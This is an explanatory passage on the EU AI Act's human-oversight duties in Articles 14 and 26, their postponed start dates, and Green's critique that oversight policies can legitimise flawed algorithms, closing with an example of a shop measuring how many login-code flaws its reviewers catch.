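Article 14, which the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) quotes, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone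 acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. A bank could not meet this duty by assigning a junior clerk who doesn't understand the credit model or isn't allowed to overrule it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

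The Act doesn't specify how much an overseer must understand, how to test that understanding, how long each decision should take or how many decisions one person can oversee. Bodkin and colleagues note that it leaves the extent of understanding vague, and *The European commitment to human-centered technology* finds the Act's criteria hard to put into practice and the process for verifying them ambiguous. A law that covers both credit scores and medical devices has to be somewhat vague. But an organisation could train its overseers for an afternoon, give them a stop button and claim to comply, and an inspector would have no agreed standard for showing that the overseers can't do the job.

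Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they expect. The policies still legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can adopt one and point to the human who oversees it. This makes the public feel safer and lets the agency and its supplier escape some of the responsibility.

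Green's argument concerns government decisions about people. The evidence on code review is less discouraging, since skilled reviewers do find many flaws. Green's argument is strongest where an organisation has never measured what its overseers catch. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. For the shop, this would mean measuring what share of the flaws in login code its reviewers catch before it treats their signatures as a reason to release anything.
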